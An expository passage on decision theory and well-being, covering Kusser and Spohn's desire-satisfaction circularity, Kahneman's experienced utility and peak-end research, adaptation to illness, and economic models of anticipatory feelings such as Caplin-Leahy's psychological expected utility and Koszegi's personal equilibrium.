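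When wanting something makes it less enjoyable, the equation has no solution. Someone who wants the job with strength 8 can expect an enjoyment of only 2, and so ought to want it less. But if they want it with strength 2, they can expect an enjoyment of 8, and so ought to want it more.

This second difficulty depends on the sudden change at 5. If the chance of satisfaction instead falls steadily from 0.8, when the person does not want the job at all, to 0.2, when they want it with strength 10, the equation is x = 8 − 0.6x and the solution is 5. Kusser and Spohn accept that there may always be a solution if probabilities change without jumps. But there can be more than one. If desire helps and the chance of satisfaction rises steeply but smoothly around 5, there are still solutions near 2 and 8, and a third appears between them.

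### Attempts to avoid the circle

The circle arises for anyone who values some of their own feelings for their own sake, even if they also value justice, knowledge or other people's welfare. The argument therefore applies to more people than the few who believe in hedonism. Someone with these mixed values still has to work out how much a job is worth given that it may satisfy them. Giving up hedonism adds other reasons for or against the job, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much weight to give that satisfaction.

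Another reply is to redefine utility as satisfaction, as Bentham did. On this view, wanting a job just means expecting satisfaction from it. Kusser and Spohn object that this leaves desire out of the account altogether, since it mentions only future satisfaction and present beliefs about it. If the theorist puts desire back by calling these expectations desires, hedonism becomes true by definition. The circle also returns in a new form. The woman's expectation that a baby will make her happy may itself affect whether it does, so to know how much happiness to expect, she must know how much she already expects. (Economists later built models around expectations that confirm themselves in this way.)

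The opposite move is to redefine satisfaction as getting what one wants. Kant described happiness as the state of a rational being for whom everything goes according to wish and will, and John Rawls similarly called people happy when their rational plans are going well. If satisfaction is only this, a person who wants the job and gets it is satisfied by definition. Kusser and Spohn reply that people too often get what they want without being satisfied.

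Heathwood gives a more careful version of this move in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, holding that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire. Roughly, people are pleased when they want something and believe they have it. This may explain some disappointments, because a person can stop wanting a thing by the time they get it. But it doesn't remove the circularity. If pleasure consists partly of desire, how much pleasure the job will bring depends on how much the person will want it once they have it, and their present desire may well influence that.

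Kusser and Spohn argue that the strength of a person's whole desire affects enjoyment, not just the strength of the intrinsic part. If only intrinsic desires mattered, the person would know them in advance, and the ordinary calculation could go ahead. But the woman's desire for a baby includes a desire for the baby itself, the costs of having one, a wish to please her husband or parents, and the happiness she hopes for, and all of these together affect how she feels. A person might also have no intrinsic desire for a profession, and want it only for the earnings and the satisfaction, yet find it more satisfying because they want it. For these cases Kusser and Spohn give up the assumption that total utility is the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic utility.

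The last objection is that nobody can both enjoy tennis because they want to play it and want to play it because they enjoy it. But "because" has two meanings here. In the first statement it introduces a cause of the enjoyment, and in the second a reason for the desire. Kusser and Spohn think both statements can be true if expected enjoyment is a reason for players to keep a desire they already have. It can't be a premise from which they first derive the desire.

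### Choosing the highest solution

When the equation has several solutions, a person might pick the highest, since it promises the most satisfaction. In the job example, they would want the job with strength 8 and take it. Kusser and Spohn mention this rule but have two reasons to doubt that anyone could deliberate with it.

Their first reason is that people rarely know the probabilities. Someone who has never free climbed has little idea how satisfying it would be, and even less how satisfying it would be if they really wanted to do it. People can give plausible answers only for satisfactions they have experienced and desires they have pursued.

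The other reason is that people cannot simply adopt the desires that the equation recommends. In an essay in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), Elijah Millgram argues that we cannot normally acquire a desire by deciding to have it, and that this is no accident of human psychology. A person who works out that they would be happier if they wanted the job with strength 8 may still want it with strength 2. If they take the job anyway, they can expect a satisfaction of 2, when they could have had a sure 5.

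Even with full control over our desires, we might not want to follow the rule. *The Desire Machine*, an essay on well-being, imagines a device that makes people desire everything that actually happens. Its users feel no frustration, but they also lose any motivation to change things and become lethargic. If we judge desires only by the satisfaction they bring once we have them, the easiest desires to satisfy are the best, and it seems we should use the machine. The essay's solution is to give more weight to satisfied desires whose objects are worth desiring, which requires a standard other than satisfaction.

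Kusser and Spohn use the equation to assess desires that people already have. Their examples are someone for whom the thrill of rock 'n' roll has faded and someone whose love has worn out. Such people desire something more strongly than the satisfaction it now gives them justifies, so it is rational for the desire to change. But the equation doesn't determine what they should want instead. They could also restore the balance by learning to enjoy the thing again, for instance by paying attention to different parts of it.

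### Replies, and how common the circle is

Philosophers have published very little in reply. Broome's *The mutual determination of wants and benefits* (1994) argues that decision theory can easily handle cases in which wanting a thing and benefiting from it affect each other, but a University of Bristol record of the article lists only one later citation. Spohn later developed models of how beliefs and desires cause actions, but his *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* applies them to other puzzles, including Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted what the chooser will do.

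The circle does not refute the theory's axioms, which require only that preferences be consistent and don't determine how much people should want things. Someone who ranks the job above the sure alternative can satisfy every axiom, and so can someone who ranks it below. But the vendor could start with sums of money and work out whether to order ice cream, while the person considering the job has to settle how much they want it before the theory can help.

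Describing the outcomes in more detail, as defenders of the theory did to account for regret, does not solve this problem. We can assign a value of 8 to "the job, strongly wanted" and 2 to "the job, weakly wanted", but the person can choose only whether to take the job. Which outcome they get depends on a desire they have not yet formed.

How often this happens depends on how strongly desire affects enjoyment. Kusser and Spohn recognize that the effect is sometimes negligible, and that moral considerations may decide a choice regardless of what the person would enjoy. They describe a diner who tries an exotic dish, doesn't especially like it, and expects less from it next time. If wanting the dish does not change its taste, the ordinary calculation works. The same is probably true of much physical comfort and of relief from pain, which Butler had already treated as an exception.

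Even where desire does affect enjoyment, the equation may have only one solution. It can have more than one only if, over some range, each extra unit of desire adds at least one unit of expected satisfaction on average. Suppose the job has a 30% chance of satisfying someone who doesn't want it at all, and each unit of desire adds five percentage points to that chance. Then x = 3 + 0.5x, and the only solution is 6. The person can also approach this solution by starting with a guess and repeating the calculation. A guess of 2 gives 4, then 5, then 5.5. Any first guess leads towards 6, so the job is better than the sure alternative worth 5.

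Kusser and Spohn expected equations with several solutions to be quite common, but they gave examples rather than measurements. The football and pregnancy examples show that desire affects feelings, so the circle itself is probably common. They do not show how often the effect is strong enough to produce two solutions. It is most likely to be that strong when people have to commit to something for years before they can enjoy it, such as a demanding career, a marriage or a child. People also have the least experience with these choices, so they may not be able to tell whether their own case has one solution or two.

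## Measuring experience moment by moment (from the 1990s)

Someone considering a demanding job could ask people who already have one how they feel during the working day, or think back to similar jobs of their own. Both methods depend on finding out how an experience felt, which can't be inferred from choices because the same choices between gambles fit many different levels of happiness. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several collaborators recorded people's feelings as they happened and compared these records with what those people later remembered and chose.

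### The patient with two toasters

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives an electric shock when the toast comes out. The patient gasps and pulls away, so the shock clearly hurts, but by the next morning the patient has forgotten it and has no preference between the toasters. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility but different experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels.

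An economist who looked only at the patient's choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good. If utility is whatever a person's choices imply, no choice can fail to maximize it. With a separate measure of experience, evidence could show that a choice was a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish several kinds of utility that such a measure might involve:

- Instant utility is how pleasant or unpleasant a moment is, as people report it at the time or as instruments record it.
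- Remembered utility is a person's later judgment of a whole episode.
- Predicted utility is what a person believes about how an experience will feel.
- Total utility is the value of a whole episode, calculated from the record of instant utility by explicit rules.

This depends on measuring instant utility. Kahneman and colleagues argue that pleasure is no more private than loudness or warmth, which psychologists measure by asking people for ratings. Ratings of loudness rise regularly with the physical intensity of a sound, and the pattern is similar from person to person. The same is true of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Feelings also have a natural zero, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which utilities from gambles lack. The stimulus that produces a neutral feeling can change. For example, if one hand is in warm water and the other in slightly warmer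 water, both eventually feel neither hot nor cold. But Kahneman and colleagues hold that the neutral feeling itself stays constant and can help to match one person's scale with another's.

These regularities are good evidence that ratings track something real. They do not rule out Jevons's possibility that one person feels everything a thousand times more strongly than another, since both might give the same ratings. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also doubts that the scale's zero stays fixed when a person's life changes. Someone who has become rich enough to eat caviar may rate tuna lower, and it is hard to tell whether the enjoyment has fallen or the scale has moved. This matters less in an hour-long experiment.

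### What people remember of pain and pleasure

In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short films without plots. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. Viewers slid a knob to record their feelings continuously, and afterwards rated each film as a whole.

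The average of how people felt at the most intense moment and at the final moment predicted these ratings well, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. The correlation was 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. After allowing for this average, the length of the film made almost no difference (0.06 and −0.02), which psychologists call duration neglect.

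Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same patterns in patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the total pain. Their later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which averaged 23 minutes and varied greatly. For another 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average of these estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings just as well (0.71). An observer could thus judge pain accurately enough to predict how patients would rate it, although Robbins had argued that nobody can look into another person's mind.

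Suppose a patient rates pain from 0 to 10 once a minute. A short examination produces ratings of 2 and 8. A longer one begins with the same ratings, then continues for two milder minutes, rated 5 and 3.

| Ratings | Peak-end score | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 2, 8, 5, 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 18 |

The extra minutes raise the total from 10 to 18, because the patient is still in pain. But they lower the peak-end score from 8 to 5.5, so the patient should remember the longer examination as less unpleasant.

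*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this prediction on 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told the patients which group they were in. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other, and the extended group remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). However, total pain, estimated as average pain multiplied by average length, was about the same in both groups (97 for the extended group and 99 for the other). The extended group had slightly milder pain earlier on, apparently by chance, so the trial does not directly show people preferring an experience with more pain in it.

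In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) put 32 male students through two trials. In the short trial, each student kept a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then left it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters, without telling them, gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasantly cold. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat with 37 new participants, 24 chose the long trial.

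The students tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, so they do not seem to have accepted extra pain in exchange for a better memory. They were wrong, because the long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and more. On average they judged the lengths correctly but did not use this knowledge. One student compared the lengths after choosing and muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". When people see descriptions of two such trials side by side, they almost always choose the shorter.

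### How the peak-end rule has held up

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from research on the peak-end rule. They found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgments, and essentially no effect of duration. But the average over the whole experience predicted later judgments about as well as the peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered pain correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with pain at the worst moment and 0.33 with pain in the final minutes. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how people remembered a demanding mental task, while the total did not.

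Most early experiments used short, uniform experiences, such as pain or an unpleasant noise. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with both happy and violent scenes. Average feelings predicted the students' memories better than peaks and ends did, although this was a small study of a single film. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in everyday life. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced later judgments of well-being, but the effect depended on how the researchers worded the question and on whether they defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week.

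The rule may also weaken with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites research in which peaks and ends stopped predicting judgments well somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. It also cites surveys from three countries in which people judging a whole day largely ignored how it ended, and the time-weighted average of their feelings best predicted their judgments.

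The case for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the case for a special role of peaks and ends. But memory would still be an unreliable guide to total pain if it followed the average instead of the peak-end rule. In the table, the longer examination also has the lower average, so a patient who remembers only the average will still prefer it. Averages and totals are sure to rank experiences the same way only when the experiences last equally long. People may correctly judge which of two days was better, but still misjudge whether a short, sharp illness was worse than a long, mild one.

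Predictions can go wrong even without a misleading memory. Kahneman and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition. They also suggest that people judge what it is like to live with paralysis by imagining becoming paralysed. Someone who chooses by expected happiness may thus satisfy every axiom of expected utility while misjudging how happy each outcome would make them.

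### Why add up the moments?

To call the students' choice a mistake, we need a standard for comparing whole experiences. Edgeworth had proposed the area under the curve of pleasure over time. Kahneman and colleagues derived a similar rule from axioms. A utility profile gives the level of instant utility at every point in an episode, and the axioms, apart from some technical conditions, are these:

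- Neutral additions: adding a period that feels neither good nor bad does not change total utility.
- Better moments: raising instant utility at any time never lowers total utility.
- Separability: if one profile is better than another, it remains better when the same profile comes before both of them or after both of them.

These axioms hold if and only if there is a function v that never falls as instant utility rises, is zero at the neutral point, and ranks profiles by

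∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v converts the ratings into values, and the integral adds these up over time.

The proof first divides an episode into at least three equal periods, each with a constant level of instant utility, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Because of separability, what happens in some periods does not affect how we should compare the others. A theorem by the economist William Gorman then lets us write the total as V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ). If only one period is not neutral, it does not matter whether the neutral time comes before or after it, because neutral time adds nothing. The functions V₁ to Vₙ must therefore all be the same, and making the periods shorter turns the sum into the integral.

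Judgments about duration can help determine v. Mitrouchev gives the example of an observer who judges that one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, so the value of −5 must be twice the value of −3. If the ratings already form a suitable interval scale, we can skip this step and add the ratings themselves, as in the table.

The observer might count the worse minute double because it feels twice as bad or because they think the worst moments deserve extra weight, and we can't tell which from their judgment about minutes.

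The argument against the students' choice requires only the axioms about neutral additions and better moments, not separability. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial leaves its total utility unchanged. Replacing those seconds with 30 painful ones produces the long trial and cannot raise the total, so the long trial cannot be better than the short one.

### Does the order of experiences matter?

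The full theory implies that only the amount of time spent at each level of instant utility matters, so reordering the same moments doesn't change their total. Mitrouchev questions this with the example of a man who plays football and has a beer. If he plays first, he rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the game −3, for a total of 2.

Kahneman and colleagues can answer that their axioms apply to feelings rather than to events. The order changes how the man feels, and the ratings already reflect this. Their sum correctly favours football first, so the example is not a problem for separability. A real counterexample would need the same feelings in a different order. Suppose one person has twenty bad years followed by twenty good ones, and another has twenty equally good years followed by twenty equally bad ones. The theory counts their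 lives as equally good, but someone might reasonably prefer the life that improves.

The theory also assumes time neutrality, which means that a feeling counts the same whenever it occurs. Economists usually allow people to care less about the distant future. Kahneman and colleagues reply that this makes sense for someone choosing at a particular date, but the total utility of an experience is not judged from any date. Mitrouchev discusses a defence of time neutrality by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined someone indifferent to any pain on future Tuesdays. This person would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. His argument is convincing for arbitrary dates, but people may have reasons to care especially about how their lives end.

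In a study reported in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008), participants considered patients who would spend their last month in intensive care, and stated how much healthy life they would give up to make that month better. The median was 8.3 months for better pain relief, more control over their surroundings, a say in treatment and support for the family. If a healthy month is worth 5 on a scale from −10 to 10, giving up 8.3 months means losing 41.5 points, but improving a single month can add at most 20.

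Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people may care about the overall shape of a life as well as the sum of its moments. But the peak-end rule would also lead people to give up too much for a better ending. Their answers could therefore reflect either a considered view about death or the same neglect of duration that misled the students in the cold-water experiment.

### Separating an episode from the rest of a life

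Even if adding up moments is correct, we still have to decide which moments belong to an outcome. Kahneman and colleagues count the slide shows and stories after a safari in Kenya as part of the safari's value. The memory of a painful examination may cause dread before the next one, or lead the patient to avoid it. Patients in the colonoscopy trial who ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences were less likely to return than those who ranked it as the mildest (45% against 64%). A longer procedure that adds discomfort on the day could therefore still improve the patient's life overall, if the patient comes back because of it and a doctor finds a cancer early.

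The evidence that extending a painful procedure persuades patients to return for another is weak. Over about five years, 53% of the patients who had the extended procedure returned, compared with 48% of the others. The difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) considers whether doctors should extend painful procedures for this purpose. Telling patients might remove the benefit, though nobody has tested this. Armitage argues that not telling them would fail to respect their autonomy, because most patients would want to know that a doctor was prolonging their discomfort to improve their memory of it.

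The axioms allow such later effects if the profile includes them. But the profile must then cover every moment the examination influences, which may include the rest of the patient's life. An episode has a value of its own only if it would contribute the same amount to any life, and it is hard to think of important experiences that would.

Kahneman came to doubt that moments mattered most to people. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that people want to be satisfied with their lives as they remember them more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. Mitrouchev suggests that this could lead back to decision utility, since people's choices often follow their memories. He also cites a study in which British households' choices agreed closely, on average, with their reported well-being.

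Agreement on average does not rule out serious mistakes in particular cases. A person can also value good memories without wanting to act on false ones. The students who chose the long trial did so only because they were wrong about which trial had hurt more.

### Adaptation to illness

Loewenstein and Ubel object that even an accurate record of people's feelings can lead to the wrong conclusion. They describe a study that used handheld computers to ask kidney dialysis patients and healthy people about their moods at random times for a week. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. Many people adapt emotionally to serious illness, although adaptation is neither universal nor complete.

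Yet patients often say they would sacrifice a great deal to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, to imagine they had ten years to live. The median patient would give up 18 of the 120 months to have normal bowel function. If a patient's mood averages 6 with the colostomy, the monthly scores add up to 720 over ten years. Mood would have to average about 7.1 over the remaining 102 months to match that total, but the patients' moods were already similar to those of people without colostomies.

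When patients rate their lives, they do not seem to use the scale more generously than other people do. Loewenstein and Ubel asked patients with diabetes or emphysema, and people without these illnesses, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients did not give generally higher ratings. In another study, people with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether the caller claimed to represent their clinic or a general university survey.

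Another possibility is that patients overestimate how happy they would be if they were healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel have some evidence against a similar explanation for healthy people's fear of disability. They asked participants to think about how their emotional reactions to past events had faded. This raised their estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputation, but did not significantly change how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. The participants seem to have cared about more than their mood, though their choices were hypothetical.

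Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that people also value meaning, a wide range of feelings and the ability to do things, even things they may never choose to do. A government that cared only about average mood might see little reason to prevent paralysis. But Loewenstein and Ubel do not recommend relying on choices alone, because people are often wrong about how things will feel when they choose. They would give people good information about experience and let them decide how much it should count.

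Kahneman and colleagues had allowed for this by restricting their theory to cases in which "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant criterion, and they acknowledged that these do not include all human outcomes. The toasters are an easy case because they differ only in the pain they cause. Careers and children are harder cases because people may value them for reasons that a record of their feelings would not include. Measurement cannot settle the value judgment, but it can show how much better or worse a person would feel if they chose something else.

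Where the judgment favours experience, a record of moments can provide the amounts of happiness that choices between gambles did not settle. It still does not determine how much risk a person should take with that happiness, because the axioms about time do not cover chance. If a treatment may fail, the record would also have to include the days spent waiting for the result. How the patient feels during those days may depend on the chance of failure, so changing that chance could change the experience.

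## Hope, anxiety and disappointment in the utility function (2001 to 2010)

Waiting a month for a test result can make a patient anxious, whatever the result turns out to be. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, includes such feelings directly in the utility function. The theory keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but applies them to choices among lotteries over states of mind. Money and health matter because of the states of mind they produce.

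### States of mind as outcomes

The theory has two periods, before and after the uncertainty ends. An outcome is a pair of mental states, one for each period, such as "an anxious month, then relief" or "a calm month, then shock". People rank lotteries over these pairs, and their rankings satisfy the usual axioms, including independence. The 1944 theorem then gives a utility function over the pairs, without any change to the proof.

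The next step connects feelings to the world, since a person can buy insurance but not a calm month. Caplin and Leahy assume a function φ that gives the feeling a person has in the first period when facing a lottery ℓ over later physical outcomes. If the utilities of the two periods add up, and the physical outcomes z₁, …, zₙ have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

U(ℓ) = u(φ(ℓ)) + p₁v(z₁) + p₂v(z₂) + … + pₙv(zₙ),

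where u is the utility of the feeling beforehand and v(z) is the utility of the feeling that z brings when it arrives. Everything after the first term is ordinary expected utility. The first term is not an average over outcomes, because the person has a single feeling about the whole lottery. Changing one possible result can therefore change how it feels to wait for all the others. Someone may satisfy the independence axiom for states of mind and still violate it for sums of money.

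In his lecture slides *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011), Caplin holds that the independence axiom is as reasonable as ever for these outcomes. This is plausible, because hope and dread are the usual reasons for doubting the axiom, and they are now part of the outcomes. But the theory also requires preferences over some strange lotteries, including one that gives a 90% chance of good health to a person who feels the dread of someone with a 50% chance. People with correct beliefs can never face this lottery, and Caplin compares it to the thought experiments that Savage relied on. He adds that such lotteries may still be possible when someone else is involved, such as a doctor who knows more than the patient.

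### Refusing a free test

Caplin and Leahy cite a study in which the psychologist Caryn Lerman and colleagues offered 396 people the results of a genetic test for a high risk of breast cancer. Of these, 169 (43%) declined to hear the result, though another account gives 46%. Ordinary expected utility theory cannot easily explain this, because free information can only improve a person's decisions, and anyone who finds it useless can ignore it.

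Suppose a person has a 10% chance of an illness and can take a free test that is always right. The test leaves 10% of people certain that they are ill and 90% certain that they are not. How this affects their anxiety depends on how anxiety grows with the believed probability p:

| Cost of anxiety | Without the test | Average with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10p² | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10p | 1 | 1 |
| 10√p | 3.2 | 1 |

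On the first curve, a slight suspicion of illness causes little anxiety, but certainty causes a great deal. The test raises average anxiety by 0.9, so a rational person refuses it unless the result brings benefits worth more than 0.9 on average. If only people who are ill can benefit, treatment has to be worth more than 9 to each of them. On the last curve, even a slight suspicion causes a lot of anxiety, and the person should take the test even if no treatment exists.

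Botond Kőszegi, an economist then at Berkeley, studied this trade-off in *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (2003). He found that anxiety should keep people away from doctors only when the news could be very bad. Suppose a patient's anxiety is 10p², where p is the risk they believe they face, and a check-up is equally likely to raise or lower p by d. The check-up then raises average anxiety by 10d². If better treatment is worth 0.5d, a check-up that can move p by 2 percentage points adds 0.004 of anxiety and 0.01 of benefit, so the patient goes. One that can move p by 10 points adds 0.1 of anxiety and only 0.05 of benefit, so the patient stays at home.

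In the usual economic account, people with more serious symptoms have more to gain from a doctor and should be quicker to see one. Kőszegi cites evidence of the opposite, including a study in which women whose breast symptoms were getting worse delayed longer than women whose symptoms were stable or fading. He thinks fear is a plausible explanation, but doesn't claim that the evidence proves it or supports the details of his model. In his model, fear does not matter when every possible diagnosis is fully curable, because then no diagnosis is bad news.

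A vaguer test may suit an anxious person better than either a perfect test or none. Suppose a laboratory clears half of the healthy people and gives everyone else the same warning. The warned group is 55% of the total and includes everyone who is ill, so each member has a risk of about 18%. With the first curve, average anxiety is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for no test and 1 for a perfect test. Everyone who is ill can still get treatment, although many healthy people will get it too. Schweizer and Szech (2016), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, find that the best tests in their model have this form, where a good result proves that the patient will stay healthy but a bad result leaves some hope.

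### Plans that do not survive the wait

Suppose someone must choose in December between a sure outcome worth 10 and a gamble worth 11 on average. If she expects to gamble, she will worry all year, which lowers her utility by 3. In January she prefers the sure outcome, because the gamble is worth only 8 after subtracting the worry. But by December the worry is in the past, and she prefers the gamble. If she foresees this in January, she will worry all year and end up with 8. She would give up as much as 2 to bind herself to the sure outcome.

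Caplin and Leahy's theory produces such reversals because the later self no longer counts the earlier feelings. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, shows that a plan can fail even if the person counts them equally at both times. Someone is going to a restaurant and has these utilities, before and during the meal:

| | Eats a light meal | Eats a rich meal |
|---|---|---|
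| Expected a light meal | 2 | 3 |
| Expected a rich meal | 0 | 1 |

A diner gets a utility of 2 if she expects a light meal and eats it, and 1 if she expects a rich meal and eats it. But once she is at the table, eating the rich meal gives her 1 more than eating the light one, whatever she expected. She knows she will therefore choose the rich meal, so she can't sincerely expect the light one, and she gets 1. She would do best if she expected the light meal and then ate the rich one, but a person who predicts her own behaviour correctly can't surprise herself.

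### Expectations that confirm themselves

The restaurant example goes beyond Caplin and Leahy's theory, because the value of a meal depends on what the person expected to eat. In their theory, feelings about the future count in addition to later outcomes but do not change how good those outcomes are. A theorist can therefore work out the later choice first and then the earlier feelings. This method fails when expectations affect how good an outcome is, because the choice and the expectation then depend on each other, much as desire and satisfaction do in Kusser and Spohn's equation.

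Kőszegi's solution is personal equilibrium, in which a person correctly expects what they will choose, and that choice is the best one given the expectation. He proves that at least one personal equilibrium exists if people can also choose any random mixture of their options. Without these mixtures, there may be no equilibrium, because expecting to choose any one option can make another option better.

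There may also be several equilibria. One of Kőszegi's examples is a basketball player recovering from knee surgery. Suppose that hope makes training easier for her, so that her utilities are these:

| | Trains | Does not train |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to train | 3 | 2 |
| Expected not to train | 0 | 1 |

If she expects to train, she will, and her utility is 3. If she expects not to, she won't, and her utility is 1. Either expectation turns out to be correct. She would be better off expecting to train, but if she already expects not to, training gives her a utility of only 0, and choosing to train can't change what she expected.

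Shopping can have the same structure. In a theory that Kőszegi developed with Matthew Rabin, people compare what they get with what they expected and feel losses more strongly than gains. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper. On top of this ordinary value, she counts gains once and losses twice. If the shoes cost $80 and she expected to buy them, buying is worth 100 − 80 = 20. If she leaves without them, she loses the shoes and gains the money, which is worth −200 + 80 = −120, so she buys. If she expected not to buy, buying is worth 20 + 100 − 160 = −40 and leaving is worth 0, so she leaves. At any price between about $67 and $150, she does whatever she expected to do. If the price is $120 and she expected to buy, she will pay $20 more than the shoes are worth to her.

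Kőszegi and Rabin suggested that people can usually settle on the plan with the highest utility. Kőszegi accepts this for many situations but doubts that a person with a gloomy view of life can simply adopt a hopeful one. Choosing the highest solution to Kusser and Spohn's equation raised the same difficulty.

In another of Kőszegi's examples, small changes in mood can have large effects. People aim for the self-control they expected to have, plus or minus an amount that depends on their mood. Suppose self-control ranges from 0 to 10 and a slightly bad mood takes off 1. Someone who expects 6 will manage 5, someone who expects 5 will manage 4, and so on, so the only expectation that comes true is 0. If a slightly good mood adds 1, the only expectation that comes true is 10.

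Options that nobody takes can also affect behaviour. In a longer version of the athlete's story, she could train hard, do a mediocre job or not train at all. If she expects to train hard, she will be tempted to do a mediocre job, so she can't expect to train hard, and she ends up not training. In another version, the mediocre job is replaced with the option of hiring a motivating trainer. If she expected not to train, she would hire the trainer, so she can't keep expecting not to train. She then expects to train hard by herself, and does so without hiring the trainer.

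The idea of solving for beliefs and choices together came from game theory. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend on beliefs about what other players will do, and those beliefs must be correct. These games can model people who care about other people's opinions or intentions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) write in *Dynamic psychological games* that traditional game theory is ill-equipped to address such concerns. Kőszegi treats a person's earlier and later selves somewhat like the players in such a game.

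### Which choices give feelings away

Disappointment can make people want information even if they do not mind living with uncertainty. Suppose an employee will get a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000. If she waits until it arrives, she will be disappointed or pleasantly surprised. If disappointment hurts more than surprise pleases, she would rather find out now. (Kőszegi leaves out the disappointment she may feel on being told.)

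But she may prefer knowing nothing to knowing only part of the truth. In Kőszegi's example, a job seeker is equally likely to get a great, a mediocre or a bad job, and she most fears hoping for the great job and getting the bad one. Learning everything is worth 3 more to her than learning nothing. She could also ask only whether she has got the mediocre job. Two times out of three the answer is no, which leaves her with an even chance of the great job or the bad one. Clearing up that doubt would be worth 6, so the partial answer is worth ⅔ × 6 = 4 less than the full truth, and therefore 1 less than knowing nothing.

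With so many possible feelings, it might seem that any behaviour at all could result. Kőszegi proves that this is not so. Apart from a technical assumption that later outcomes can always be better, a person who cares about anticipation will choose exactly like someone who maximizes expected utility over physical outcomes, unless they show at least one of three behaviours:

- They have several self-confirming expectations and are not indifferent between them.
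- They fail to carry out the plan they would have preferred in advance.
- They seek or avoid information that cannot affect any decision.

The proof rules these out in turn. People who carry out their preferred plans can rely on the plan that looks best beforehand. If they are also indifferent among all their self-confirming plans, every plan they might follow is as good as that one. And if they don't care when they learn the result, the value of a lottery is an ordinary expected utility, the average of the values its outcomes would have if people had fully expected them.

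The theorem makes the theory testable, but it also implies that strong feelings can be impossible to detect from a person's choices. In the earlier table, someone whose anxiety lowers their utility by 10p suffers from it, but behaves like a calm person who finds the illness itself 10 units worse. In a starker example from Kőszegi, one person cares only about what will happen and another cares only about what they expect to happen. If both have correct beliefs, they make the same choices in every decision.

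Choices between tests don't reveal which beliefs a person likes either. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, prove that two people who want opposite things to be true can choose all the same sources of information. Suppose that believing they are ill with probability p gives one person a utility of −10p² and another a utility of 20p − 10p². The second person likes to believe that they are ill, perhaps because a diagnosis would explain their symptoms. Certainty of illness gives the first person a utility of −10 and the second a utility of 10. If the risk is 10%, taking a conclusive test changes the first person's expected utility from −0.1 to −1 and the second person's from 1.9 to 1, so both lose 0.9. The extra 20p doesn't affect any choice of test, because a person who reasons correctly expects a test to leave their belief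 unchanged on average.

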